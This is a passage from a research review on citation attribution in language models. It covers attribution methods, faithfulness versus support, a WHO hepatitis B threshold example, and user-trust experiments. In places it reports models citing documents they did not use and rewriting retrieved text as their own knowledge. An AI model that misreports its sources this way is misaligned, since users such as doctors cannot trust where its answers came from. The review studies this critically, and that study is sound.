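| Leave-one-out, ten passages | 11 | Probabilities | 0.61 |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 | Probabilities | 0.51 (one model) |
| Exact Shapley values, ten passages | 1,024 | Probabilities | Not tested |
| MIRAGE | 2, plus a gradient computation for each context-sensitive token | Model weights | Not tested |
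| Comparing one word's probabilities with and without passages | 2 | Probabilities | 0.79 |

Several groups have found ways to reduce the computation this takes. *AttriBoT* (2024) estimates leave-one-out effects by reusing stored computations and substituting models that take less compute to run. A faster version of leave-one-out still misses duplicated facts, though. Liaw and colleagues proved that the number of runs needed for a given accuracy doesn't have to grow with the length of the input, as long as interactions between pieces of text are weak enough. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes a method that uses the model's attention weights and takes less than half the time of a single run. The method learns how to use the weights, which seems important, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that simply averaging them worked well on one model and badly on another.

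ContextCite's score of 0.51 is consistent with its good results elsewhere, because it was designed to predict the effect of deleting text. Abbas and colleagues explain that deleting a passage often makes little difference when the same fact remains in another passage or in the model's memory, even if the model used the deleted passage. In *Attributing Response to Context*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared methods on a different task, which was to find the sentence that human annotators had marked as the evidence. Their own method removes one sentence at a time and measures the change in the model's probabilities for all possible tokens, not just the ones it wrote. It beat ContextCite and MIRAGE, but the sentence the annotators marked isn't necessarily the one the model used either.

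The best method in the table compares the probability of a single disputed number with and without the passages. It mostly detects whether the model could produce the number without them. On Qwen2.5-7B it scored 0.78 overall, but only 0.65 on claims the model could also produce without the passages, which are the claims whose source a reader would most want to know. The method was also told which number to examine. When it had to search the whole answer, its score fell from 0.76 to 0.67. On all six models tested, more than half of the claims it flagged as coming from memory had come from the passages.

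Users of a commercial assistant can't run most of these tests. Abbas and colleagues left out the leading closed models because those models don't provide the necessary probabilities. The companies that run those models could do the tests themselves.

### Do traced sources match the model's own citations?

Qi and colleagues had two 7-billion-parameter models write long answers with citations, then replaced the citations with ones from MIRAGE, leaving the text unchanged. An entailment classifier scored both sets of citations for support, combining precision and recall. For Zephyr, the model's own citations scored 30.6% and MIRAGE's scored 45.6%. For LLaMA 2, the scores were 26.0% and 27.6%. Much of Zephyr's low score probably came from missing citations, since it left more than half of its sentences without one. Neither model had special training in citing, so the gap may be smaller for newer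 models.

One disagreement shows how hard it is to decide which citation is right. In an answer about library alarms, Zephyr wrote that entering a code can prevent false alarms and cited document 3, but that document describes using a code to stop a siren that has already gone off. MIRAGE gave the sentence no citation, and Qi and colleagues count this as correct because the document doesn't support the claim. But MIRAGE is right only if the sentence came from somewhere else. If Zephyr drew the claim from document 3 but got it wrong, the document still influenced the sentence, and a contributive method should have cited it.

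In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) compared a model's citations with the effects of removing documents. Their system deletes one document at a time and regenerates the whole answer, so it needs no access to the model's probabilities. They gave the model ten documents and asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It answered correctly and cited the two documents that the benchmark lists as evidence. One of these only weakly influenced the answer, while seven uncited documents also influenced it.

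This is a single example, because the researchers turned off the removal test for their main run of 7,405 questions to save computing time. Their definition of influence also makes a mismatch likely. A document usually counts as influential if its score is at or above the median for that question, so at least half of the documents normally qualify, but the model could cite only two. The score depends mainly on how many words change in the new answer, so it can rise when the model only rephrases the same facts.

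## If the source supports the claim, does it matter whether the model used it?

If a reader opens the cited page and understands it, the page is equally good evidence for the claim whether the model read it or answered from memory. Some researchers think a citation only needs to support the claim, but others also treat it as an account of where the answer came from. That account can be false even when the page supports the claim.

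### Evidence or explanation

The "according to" test of Rashkin and colleagues takes the first view, because it doesn't consider how the model produced the statement.

Wallat and colleagues object that checking a source is harder in fields like law and medicine, where documents are complex and a reader may need a nuanced understanding to judge them. They argue that people in these fields also need to know that the model used the document. Van Dort and Heuss give the example of a medical assistant that recalls a drug interaction from training and then cites a document that happens to confirm it. They think this matters most for people who depend on AI for information but lack the expertise to judge the sources.

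In the drug example, however, the reader gets a correct answer with a good source. Knowing that the model used the document wouldn't protect a reader who can't understand it, because the model could still have misread it. The objection is stronger when applied to the system's other answers, since citing a source the model didn't use gives the reader no reason to expect the next answer to follow its source.

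*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes a hypothetical case where a false explanation does direct harm. A model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy, and its explanation lists white blood cell count and serotonin levels as the basis, but the prediction actually depends on irrelevant details such as the number of days since the patient's last medical visit. A physician who finds the explanation medically sensible may accept a bad prediction. The physician has no easy way to check the prediction, whereas a reader given a citation can check the cited page.

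### One patient and two guidelines

The World Health Organization's 2015 guidelines on chronic hepatitis B set a treatment threshold of 20,000 international units of viral DNA per millilitre of blood (IU/mL). The March 2024 edition lowered it to 2,000 IU/mL for patients with raised levels of ALT, a liver enzyme. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* (Siepmann, Schneider et al., 2025) uses test cases built around such changes. One case describes a 36-year-old man with 3,000 IU/mL and raised ALT, who meets the new threshold but not the old one.

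Imagine a hospital assistant that learned the 2015 threshold in training. It answers from memory, then cites the current 2024 guideline without having used it. A doctor asks about a patient with 30,000 IU/mL and raised ALT, and the assistant recommends treatment. This does no harm, because the patient is above both thresholds and the 2024 guideline also recommends treatment.

The doctor then asks which patients to treat. The assistant, again citing the 2024 edition, answers that the WHO recommends treating adults with more than 20,000 IU/mL and raised ALT. The guideline technically supports this sentence, because anyone above 20,000 is also above 2,000. But a doctor who takes 20,000 as the current threshold would leave the man with 3,000 untreated. If the assistant had taken the number from the guideline, it would have written 2,000.

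Someone who thinks support is enough could reply that the sentence shouldn't pass. Rashkin and colleagues reject answers that leave out important context or use misleading wording, so a careful annotator might well fail it. And if the assistant had said that the man with 3,000 IU/mL does not qualify, the guideline would contradict that answer. In either case, a doctor who opened the guideline could find the mistake.

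An automatic check might not catch this mismatch. When Abbas and colleagues changed numbers in retrieved passages, some models kept giving the number they remembered, much as the assistant does after the revision. An entailment classifier that compared each claim with its cited passage was barely better than chance at identifying these answers from Qwen2.5-7B (0.53, where 0.5 is chance). Abbas and colleagues conclude that support checks can't detect answers from memory, because the model cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That is true when the passage does agree, but none of the cited passages in this experiment contained the remembered number, so a good support check should have caught the mismatch.

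A doctor may stop opening the guideline an assistant cites because the citations have always been right before. Until the guideline is revised, an assistant that reads it and one that answers from memory could give identical answers, and both could score 100% for support. After the revision, only the assistant that reads it would be right. Knowing that an assistant relies on a document gives users a reason to expect its answers to change when the document does, which a support score on past answers doesn't provide.

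Developers can get some of the same assurance by retesting the assistant after each revision. The review *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology* recommends such testing, along with checks on citations and document versions, before doctors use these systems for live decisions.

### Do models keep following the old guideline?

Models often give outdated advice when they answer from memory. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) tested eight models on medical questions, including 512 on which the consensus had changed, and found that all eight relied on outdated knowledge.

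Giving the model the current document helps a lot. Siepmann and colleagues tested GPT-4 on five cases a few days after the WHO published its revised guideline. Seven physicians judged that its answers matched the new guideline 51% of the time when it answered from memory and 91% of the time when it was given the guideline. With the guideline, its answer about the man with 3,000 IU/mL received the highest overall rating of the five. So the imaginary assistant's mistake is probably not typical of systems that have the right document.

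*Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, a study of German neurovascular guidelines, found that retrieval raised GPT-4o-mini's share of correct answers from 20.0% to 57.6%. The study's claim that retrieval "ensures that recommendations are based on up-to-date guidelines" is too strong, because retrieval can miss the relevant text (the main cause of wrong answers in the study) and a model can disregard text it receives.

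Newer models still make mistakes with revised medical guidelines. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline for each of 1,709 revisions. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized the change in 98.0% of cases and gave clinically correct advice in 91.6%, but fully incorporated the revision in only 77.9%.

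Zeng and colleagues examined a small model, Qwen3-4B, more closely and found that 5.9% of its responses kept outdated content. Other common errors were omitting a condition or misstating the strength of a recommendation. The outdated content might not have come from the model's memory, since the old recommendation was in the prompt. The researchers didn't study citations, but a citation to the new guideline could easily make an answer with a missing condition look complete.

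Some models flag the conflict in their answers. In about a quarter of the cases that Abbas and colleagues ran on Qwen2.5-14B, the answer included both the altered number and the one the model had memorized, and said that the source seemed wrong. This was rare or absent in the other five models. A similar warning from the hospital assistant would give the doctor a reason to check which threshold is current.

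### Ignoring contrary passages

Abbas and colleagues argue that a passage lacks "confirmatory power" if it agrees with a claim it did not produce. That doesn't seem right in general. If a model produces a claim from its training and an independently written page states the same thing, the page is additional evidence, unless the model learned the claim from that page or a copy of it. A model that only repeats the page adds no evidence of its own. The problem arises when the model selects a page because it agrees with the claim and ignores pages that don't.

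Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true. Each retrieved page states it with a probability of 0.8 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false, independently of the others. If a reader opens one page at random and it states the claim, the probability that the claim is true rises to:

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 89%

Now suppose the system retrieves ten pages and cites one that agrees with the claim, if there is one. If the claim is false, the chance that at least one page agrees is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If the claim is true, the chance is almost 100%. A supporting citation therefore raises the probability only to:

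1 / (1 + 0.65) = 61%

The cited page might be the same in both cases, but in the second the reader doesn't know what the other nine pages contain. The difference would be smaller if the pages copied one another, since they would tend to agree anyway.

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) argues that one supporting source is enough to accept a claim if the available sources are up to date, trustworthy and do not contradict each other. The open web doesn't meet these conditions, and neither does a hospital library that holds both WHO editions. An assistant could retrieve both and ignore the 2024 edition, and its citation of the 2015 edition would still fully support the claim that the threshold is 20,000.

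Requiring faithful citations wouldn't solve this, because a citation to the 2015 edition is faithful if the assistant took the number from it. A faithful citation identifies a source the model used, but not the sources it rejected. A system could reveal those by comparing each claim with everything it retrieved and showing the reader any passage that contradicts the claim.

### Why readers can't rate faithfulness

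Readers can only rate what they see, and a faithful citation can look identical to an unfaithful one, as in the example about Germany's capital. Using more readers or more expert ones wouldn't help.

This is why Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness. They also exclude answer keys written by people, because these reflect what the model should have done.

People have some chance of telling whether an answer came from the passages or from the model's memory when a researcher has altered the passages, because the two sources then usually give different answers. Abbas and colleagues showed three annotators 120 questions with the altered passages and the model's answers, and asked where each answer came from. The majority judgment matched the experiment's label 83% of the time. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the annotators thought the answer came from memory, but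 it was labelled as coming from the passage. Abbas and colleagues explain that people tend to see a plainly false answer as the model's own error, even when it repeats the passage. The labels are also debatable, because in 15 of the 18 cases the model's output included an objection to the passage.

Agarwal and colleagues suspect that training favours plausibility over faithfulness, though they argue for this without testing it. Their reasoning is that models learn from human writing and then from human raters, who reward answers that seem coherent to them.

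Some evidence suggests that plausibility and faithfulness can improve together. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) compared plausibility scores from GPT-4o with a causal measure of faithfulness and found that models with more plausible explanations tended to give more faithful ones. The researchers urge caution because the sample was small. Even a strong correlation across models wouldn't show whether any particular explanation is faithful.

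### Scoring how convincing a reference is

*Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) deliberately measures plausibility. A judge model scores the "convincingness" of references from 1 to 5, based on tone, style, objectivity, logical coherence, clarity about who or what the text refers to, and richness of evidence. The researchers hide names in the text so that the judge can't draw on prior knowledge about them. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.53 with one person's ratings, close to the 0.58 between two people's ratings.

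A convincing reference may not support the claim. In one setting with Llama-3.1-70B, the most convincing references came from a method that matches each sentence to the most similar document:

| Method | Convincingness (1 to 5) | Sentences that the cited documents support |
|---|---|---|
| Match each sentence to the most similar document | 3.86 | 22% |
| Extract supporting quotations first | 3.48 | 72% |

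The comparison is imperfect because the first method's convincingness score also covers references that the model wrote from memory. But style clearly affects the score. When the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the documents in the style of Reddit posts, the score fell from 68 to 20 out of 100.

Models in this benchmark could also cite their own memory, which allowed a different kind of unfaithful citation. When a model could not answer a question from memory, it sometimes rewrote a retrieved document and presented the result as its own knowledge. Shen and colleagues call this plagiarism and measured rates of 5% to 15%, depending on the model and method. They chose not to penalize it because "high-quality rewriting would be more helpful to users". The rewriting may be more helpful, but citing it as memory hides the source from a reader who wants to check it.

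### Which uses need faithful citations?

Agarwal and colleagues argue that healthcare, finance and law need faithful explanations, while education and storytelling benefit more from plausible ones. A student learning to calculate 5!, for example, needs to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, even if the model got the answer another way.

Worledge and colleagues divide uses by task, which seems more useful for citations. A doctor who looks up a threshold and opens the guideline needs only support, but a hospital that is deciding whether to adopt the assistant also needs to know whether its answers will follow the next revision. Worledge and colleagues are mostly concerned with sources in a model's training data, but much of their reasoning also applies to retrieved documents:

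| Use | What the person needs to know | Is support enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a fact and opening the source | Whether a reliable, current source states it | Yes |
| Fact-checking a finished text | Whether reliable sources back or contradict it | Yes, if the check includes contrary sources |
| Approving an assistant that must follow a changing guideline | Whether its answers will change with the guideline | No, unless someone retests it after each revision |
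| Finding the cause of a wrong answer | Which document misled the model, or whether the error came from memory | No |
| Paying authors whose work contributed to an answer | Which sources the model used | No |

Someone drafting a legal document may need to know both which sources support the text and which ones the model used. In an example from Worledge and colleagues, a lawyer uses a model to draft a rental contract. The lawyer needs sources that show the contract complies with local law, whether or not the model used them. They also need to know which earlier contracts the model borrowed from, in case one was written for another state.

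## Do citations raise trust even when they are wrong?

Two experiments from 2024 suggest that citations can raise trust even when they are wrong, but the effects are small. In one, citations raised people's trust in a chatbot's answers by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. In the other, references made AI search answers about 0.1 points more credible on a seven-point scale, and replacing one good link with a bad one made no detectable difference. People rarely open the sources, so most never find out whether a citation is good.

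### Random links under a chatbot's answers

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recruited 303 people online in March 2024. Each participant asked ten questions on any subject. ChatGPT answered them, and a program cut long answers to three sentences. Participants then rated their trust in each answer on a slider from 1 to 10.

Each participant saw answers with no citations, one citation or five. A citation was a number in brackets, and hovering over it showed a web address. Some participants got "valid" links, while others got random links from earlier participants' questions.

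ChatGPT wrote each answer first, and then a program searched Google for that answer and cited the top results as the "valid" links. "Valid" therefore means only that Google returned the page, and Ding and colleagues don't report checking whether the pages supported the answers. The experiment tests how people respond to citation markers rather than to sources the model used.

| Citations per answer | Average trust (1 to 10) | Answers rated |
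|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | 1,064 |
| One | 8.10 | 959 |
| Five | 8.17 | 1,017 |

Participants who saw one or five citations gave significantly higher ratings than those who saw none, but five citations raised ratings no more than one did. The gain was about a sixth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely ratings spread.

After controlling for demographics, Ding and colleagues estimated that valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations. Random citations scored 0.27 points lower than valid ones, or about 0.13 points higher than no citations. Ding and colleagues write in their abstract that the rise in trust "held true even when the citations were random", but they report no test of that 0.13-point difference. The group sizes suggest a standard error of about 0.09, so random citations may not have raised trust at all.

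Even that standard error is probably too small. Each person gave ten ratings, and the analysis treats them as if they came from ten different people. If any two ratings by the same person had a correlation of 0.3, the true standard errors would be about 1.9 times as large (√(1 + 9 × 0.3)). The gain from valid citations would still be statistically significant, but the gap between valid and random ones would not.

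Participants "checked" a citation by hovering over its number, which showed the address but not the page. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), and 42% of the participants who saw citations did it at least once. Some of these checks may have been accidental, because a mouse can pass over a number on its way elsewhere. Of the participants who saw five numbers on screen, 58% hovered at least once, compared with 25% of those who saw one.

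Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues see this as support for the theory that trust is "anti-monitoring", meaning that we supervise people less when we trust them more. But this is only a correlation. Some participants may have hovered because they already doubted the answer, while others may have lowered their rating after hovering and seeing an odd address.

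When participants checked random citations, their average rating was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Random citations that people checked therefore did no better than no citations, though the people who checked may have been more doubtful to begin with.

### One bad link in an AI Overview

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a larger experiment with 4,927 US adults and published their analysis plan in advance. They used nine search queries, including five on policy subjects such as gun control and immigration. Every participant rated all nine answers, which came from Google's AI Overviews.

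One group saw only the text of the answers. Others saw the same text with references, coloured highlighting or feedback from other users, and one group first read an explanation of how AI search works. Another group saw the text presented as an ordinary search result and learned that AI had not written it.

Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 on how accurate, believable, complete, trustworthy and biased it was. Li and Aral reversed the bias rating and averaged the five into a credibility score. They also asked whether participants would share the answer with a friend interested in the topic.

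| Comparison | Credibility | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| References, compared with text alone | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| One bad reference, compared with valid references | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Highlighting, compared with text alone | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Orange highlighting only, compared with orange and green | −0.34 | −0.49 |
| Explanation of AI search, compared with text alone | −0.01 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |
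| Negative user feedback, compared with positive | −0.21 | −0.29 |

References raised ratings by as much as if participants had added one point to one of their five ratings on slightly less than half of the answers. Negative feedback from other users lowered ratings by more than twice as much.

The evidence for the effect of references is also weaker than it first appears. Li and Aral's main analysis treats each person's nine ratings as independent, as Ding's does with ten. They also ran a test that avoids this problem by randomly reshuffling participants between groups. A gap as large as the one they found appeared in 3.0% of reshuffles for credibility and 4.4% for sharing, just below the conventional 5% threshold.

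References significantly raised credibility on three of the nine topics: whether AI will replace jobs, civilian oversight of the police, and government policy on inflation. They had no significant effect on gun control, immigration, taxes, healthcare, vaccine schedules or climate change. Firm opinions might explain the lack of an effect on gun control, but seem less likely to explain it on vaccine schedules. The differences between topics were statistically significant for credibility, but not for willingness to share.

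The answer about inflation wrongly included measures for fighting falling prices, such as cutting taxes and raising government spending, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". People still found this answer more credible when it came with references. This is only one question, but it is the most direct evidence in either experiment that citations can raise trust in a false answer.

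Li and Aral tested bad references by replacing one link in some of the answers. They did this for seven topics and left out inflation and vaccines, where the original references already conflicted with the answers. The replacement link was broken for five topics and led to an irrelevant page for the other two.

A bad link lowered credibility by an average of 0.02 points, with a margin of error of about 0.03, so a drop of more than 0.05 is unlikely. For irrelevant pages alone, the margin of error is 0.13 points. That is larger than the whole gain from references, so the experiment can't show whether irrelevant pages affect credibility.

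Li and Aral conclude that references raise trust "even when they are hallucinated, invalid or broken". That seems fair for an answer with one broken link. But they replaced only one link per answer, so they didn't test answers with several references that are all bad.

### Highlighting and explanations

Participants learned that green highlighting meant Google had found similar content online, and orange meant it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Each highlighted answer had either both colours or only orange.

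Li and Aral write that highlighting reduces trust whether the system's confidence is high or low, but their experiment doesn't really show this because nobody saw an answer with only green highlighting. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, the figures in the table imply that nearly all of the loss came from answers with only orange highlighting. Some loss of trust in those answers may be reasonable, since Li and Aral used orange for claims that had conflicting evidence online.

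The explanation of AI search was a short text adapted from Google's description, including its strengths and limitations. It had no average effect on any topic, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI. The next section covers whether explanations help people judge individual answers.

### Does it matter whether the citations are right?

The two experiments seem to conflict on whether citation accuracy affects trust. Ding's participants trusted random citations less than valid ones, while Li and Aral's didn't react to a broken link. This may be because the random links were easier to notice. Every link in that condition was irrelevant, and participants could see the address by hovering, whereas a broken link looks normal until someone clicks on it.

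But hovering probably can't explain the whole 0.27-point gap in Ding's experiment. People hovered over links in about one in ten answers. For those answers alone to cause the gap, random links would have had to lower their ratings by nearly 3 points, assuming people hovered over random and valid links about equally often. When people checked random links, the answers scored only about 0.7 points below the average for answers with valid links.

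Much of the gap therefore seems to come from answers where nobody hovered over a link, so both groups saw the same bracketed numbers. Ding and colleagues found no significant drop in trust after someone checked a random link, which makes it less likely that the gap comes from people remembering bad links from earlier questions. With only about 100 people in each group, the gap may be largely due to chance.

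The two experiments are fairly consistent with each other if a citation marker raises trust a little and source quality affects trust only among people who look at the source. Neither experiment proves this explanation, because neither randomly assigned people to open the sources.

References raised trust in Li and Aral's experiment, but the extra trust hardly changed when a reference stopped working, so it was mostly unwarranted by the standard of Jacovi, Miller and colleagues.

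Neither experiment tested citations to pages that are on the right topic but don't support the claim, which Onweller and colleagues often found in research agents' reports. People would probably notice these bad citations less often than random ones, because their URLs look sensible.

### What do the ratings measure?

Both experiments measured trust but not reliance, since participants did not have to act on an answer or use it to answer a question of their own. Ding and colleagues don't report how many of ChatGPT's answers were correct, so the trust ratings can't show whether citations led people to trust wrong answers.

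A single rating is quick to collect but hard to interpret. A user who gives 8 out of 10 might think that the answer is probably right, that the chatbot is usually reliable, or that the answer was well written. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Li and Aral's five questions give a steadier measure. Researchers often assess a scale like this with Cronbach's alpha:

alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the items / variance of their total)

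Here k is the number of items (five). Alpha is close to 1 when people who rate one item highly also tend to rate the others highly. It was between 0.87 and 0.91 for every topic, so random noise in a single item has little effect on the average.

A high alpha doesn't show what the items have in common. The questions were about the answer, so the scale measures belief in the text and can't separate it from trust in the citations. The item about bias also fit less well than the other four. Its factor loading, which measures how closely an item follows the shared score, was 0.42 to 0.56, compared with 0.68 to 0.95 for the others. This makes sense because people can think an answer is accurate but one-sided.

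Willingness to share is closer to behaviour than a credibility rating is. Li and Aral cite evidence that people's stated willingness to share political news corresponds to what they actually share. But someone might share an answer with references because a friend could follow the links, even if they don't trust the answer any more themselves. The two measures also differed when Li and Aral presented the text as an ordinary search result. Willingness to share rose by 0.14 points, but credibility rose by only 0.04, which was not significant in the reshuffling test.

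It is hard to tell from Li and Aral's click data how often participants checked sources, because they counted every click on the page, including those needed to enter the ratings. References added about 0.33 clicks and 6 seconds per answer, and the difference shrank as the experiment went on. If all the extra clicks were on sources, participants opened roughly one source for every three answers. Li and Aral also write that trust predicts behaviour, since people with more trust in an answer clicked more and spent less time on the page. But trust explained only about 0.1% of the variation in either clicks or time.

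### Newer experiments

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer. The answer was about houseplant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and it was either right or wrong. Some people saw source icons below the answer, some saw various indicators of the chatbot's confidence, and a control group saw neither.

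People who saw source icons did not trust the answer significantly more than the control group did, or rate it as significantly more accurate. This is only weak evidence against the earlier results. With about 520 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.17 standard deviations, and a lower chance after correcting for the number of comparisons. The effect in Ding's experiment was about that size, and the effect in Li and Aral's was less than half as large. People also saw only a screenshot, so they couldn't open the sources.

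Participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a five-point scale, they rated the accuracy of correct answers 3.78 on average and incorrect answers 3.63, although the wrong answer about the drug recommended a starting dose five times too high. Once Warren and colleagues revealed which answers were correct, trust depended mostly on correctness and the indicators no longer had a significant effect, but outside an experiment people often never learn whether an answer was right.

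Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight AI users. One of them took citations as a sign of how the chatbot produced its answer, saying that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research".

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes two experiments on claims about data in which citations had a more useful effect. They tended to make correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect claims less accurate. These citations showed the steps and results of the analysis in a floating window, so people could see the evidence without leaving the chat. That probably made errors much easier to notice than a link to a web page would.

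*The Rise of AI Search* (2026) says that references raise trust even when they are wrong, but it cites an earlier experiment as evidence, so it isn't a replication. A proper replication would need answers in which every reference is bad, and many more participants than Ding's experiment had.

### How often do people open the sources?

Three studies of real browsing give a better idea of how often people open sources than the experiments do:

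- Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed browsing data that the Pew Research Center collected from 900 US adults in March 2025.
- Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, followed US households on desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025.
- Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, analysed an experiment in which *The Washington Post* added AI answers to its site search for some of 37,561 readers in autumn 2024.

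| Study | What counted | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Hovering over a citation | 9.8% of answers with citations |
| Chapekis and colleagues | Going from a Google results page to a source cited in its AI Overview | About 1% of visits |
| Shi and colleagues | Visiting any outside website from ChatGPT | 5.4% of sessions |
| Lee and colleagues | Opening a cited article after a search | 14 percentage points more searches than in the control group, which had no AI answers |

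The 1% figure is the closest measure of how often people open a source in ordinary AI search. It may be somewhat too low because Chapekis and colleagues counted only the first three sources in each overview and only the next page a person visited. They also collected the overviews in April, so the sources may have changed since people saw them in March.

People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits with an AI Overview, compared with 15% of visits without one. They were also more likely to end their browsing session when they saw an overview (26% compared with 16%). These differences remained after Chapekis and colleagues controlled for query type and individual habits. But people were not randomly assigned to see overviews, so the data can't prove that the overviews caused the differences.

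The ChatGPT figure doesn't measure how often users check citations, because many sessions involved no web search and so had no web sources to open. Some users didn't have access to the search feature until February 2025. If only a quarter of sessions used search, and all the outside visits came from those, the rate among them would be about 22%. But one session can contain many answers, so the rate per answer could be much lower. Shi and colleagues found that 74.4% of households that used ChatGPT never visited an outside site from it during the ten months.

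*Washington Post* readers opened cited articles far more often than Google users did. They were on a news site whose links led to its own articles, so many of them probably wanted something to read. Lee and colleagues point out that readers may click to get more detail or to verify the answer, and they can't distinguish the two from their data. Even on this site, readers with AI answers opened 18% fewer articles per search than the control group, although they searched more often.

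Someone may open a cited page and read it without looking for the sentence that is supposed to support the claim. People can also check an answer without opening its sources, for example by running another search or asking someone who knows the subject.

Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI at least monthly. Of these, 94.7% said they verify AI answers some of the time, 3.9% said they never do, and 1.4% said they always do. Reviewing the sources was one of the most common methods. These results may be consistent with the browsing data, because someone who opens one source in a hundred could truthfully say that they sometimes check.

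## Which explanations help readers tell right answers from wrong ones?

Readers catch more errors when they see passages or accurate sources than when they see only a model's explanation. In several experiments, these explanations made people accept more answers, whether right or wrong.

### Scoring appropriate reliance

An explanation can raise trust without helping anyone. Suppose an assistant gives a reader 100 answers, of which 50 are right and 50 are wrong, and the reader decides whether to accept each one. The assistant then starts adding a fluent explanation to every answer:

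| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 20 of 50 (40%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 of 50 (20%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Gap between the two rates | 20 points | 20 points |
| Correct decisions | 20 + 40 = 60 | 40 + 20 = 60 |

The reader now accepts 70 answers instead of 30, and a questionnaire would probably find that their trust has gone up. But the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers both rose by 40 points, so the reader makes no more correct decisions than before. The share of accepted answers that are right also fell from 67% to 57%.

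The number of correct decisions can be misleading too. If 80 of the 100 answers were right and the acceptance rates stayed the same, correct decisions would rise from 48 to 72. The explanations would look successful, but a reader who accepted every answer without reading it would make 80 correct decisions. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes the more general point that taking more advice improves decisions when the AI is much more accurate than the person and harms them when it is less accurate. Researchers therefore need to report acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately.

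Signal detection theory offers a way to separate the ability to tell answers apart from the readiness to accept them. The ability is called sensitivity:

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. In the example, d′ is 0.59 with or without explanations, but the criterion changes. The criterion is how much evidence the reader needs before accepting an answer. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports a shift like this among people using decision-support systems. Their accuracy was similar across designs, but they needed less evidence to confirm a suspect when the system recommended an answer.

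Other researchers ask people for an answer before and after they see the AI's advice. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces two scores of this kind:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person started out wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person started out right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

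These scores suit a doctor who has already made a diagnosis better than someone who is searching because they don't know the answer. Researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure it. The help that researchers added for participants had a positive effect in seven experiments, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six.

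### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

An early experiment with language models found that explanations help when the model is right and do harm when it is wrong. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true or false. The claims came from a game in which people try to write claims that fool others. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, reached the right verdict on 78% of them. Each group of 16 people saw something different:

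| What people saw | Correct judgements when ChatGPT was right | Correct judgements when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| The passages and the explanation | 87% | 43% |
| One explanation for each side | 73% | 56% |

Across all the claims, people were right 74% of the time with explanations and 73% with passages. Reading an explanation took one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for the passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people with explanations followed it 65% of the time and did worse than people who had no help. Some participants said they found an explanation convincing because it quoted the passages, even when the quotes or the reasoning were wrong.

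On ChatGPT's errors, people given both the passages and the explanation were 43% accurate, compared with 35% for people given only the explanation, but the groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance. People given both took as long as those given only the passages, so they probably read the passages.

Other kinds of AI advice have produced similar results. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis in which people's decisions were about as good with AI explanations as without them. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to switch to the AI's right answer than explanations based on features of the case did. But they also made people less likely to keep their own right answer than having no explanation did.

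*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes a real case similar to the worked example. Explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they changed how often people followed advice by about the same amount whether the advice was right or wrong. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them. The researchers warn that the higher score doesn't mean people got better at recognizing wrong advice.

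### Full article, passages or explanation?

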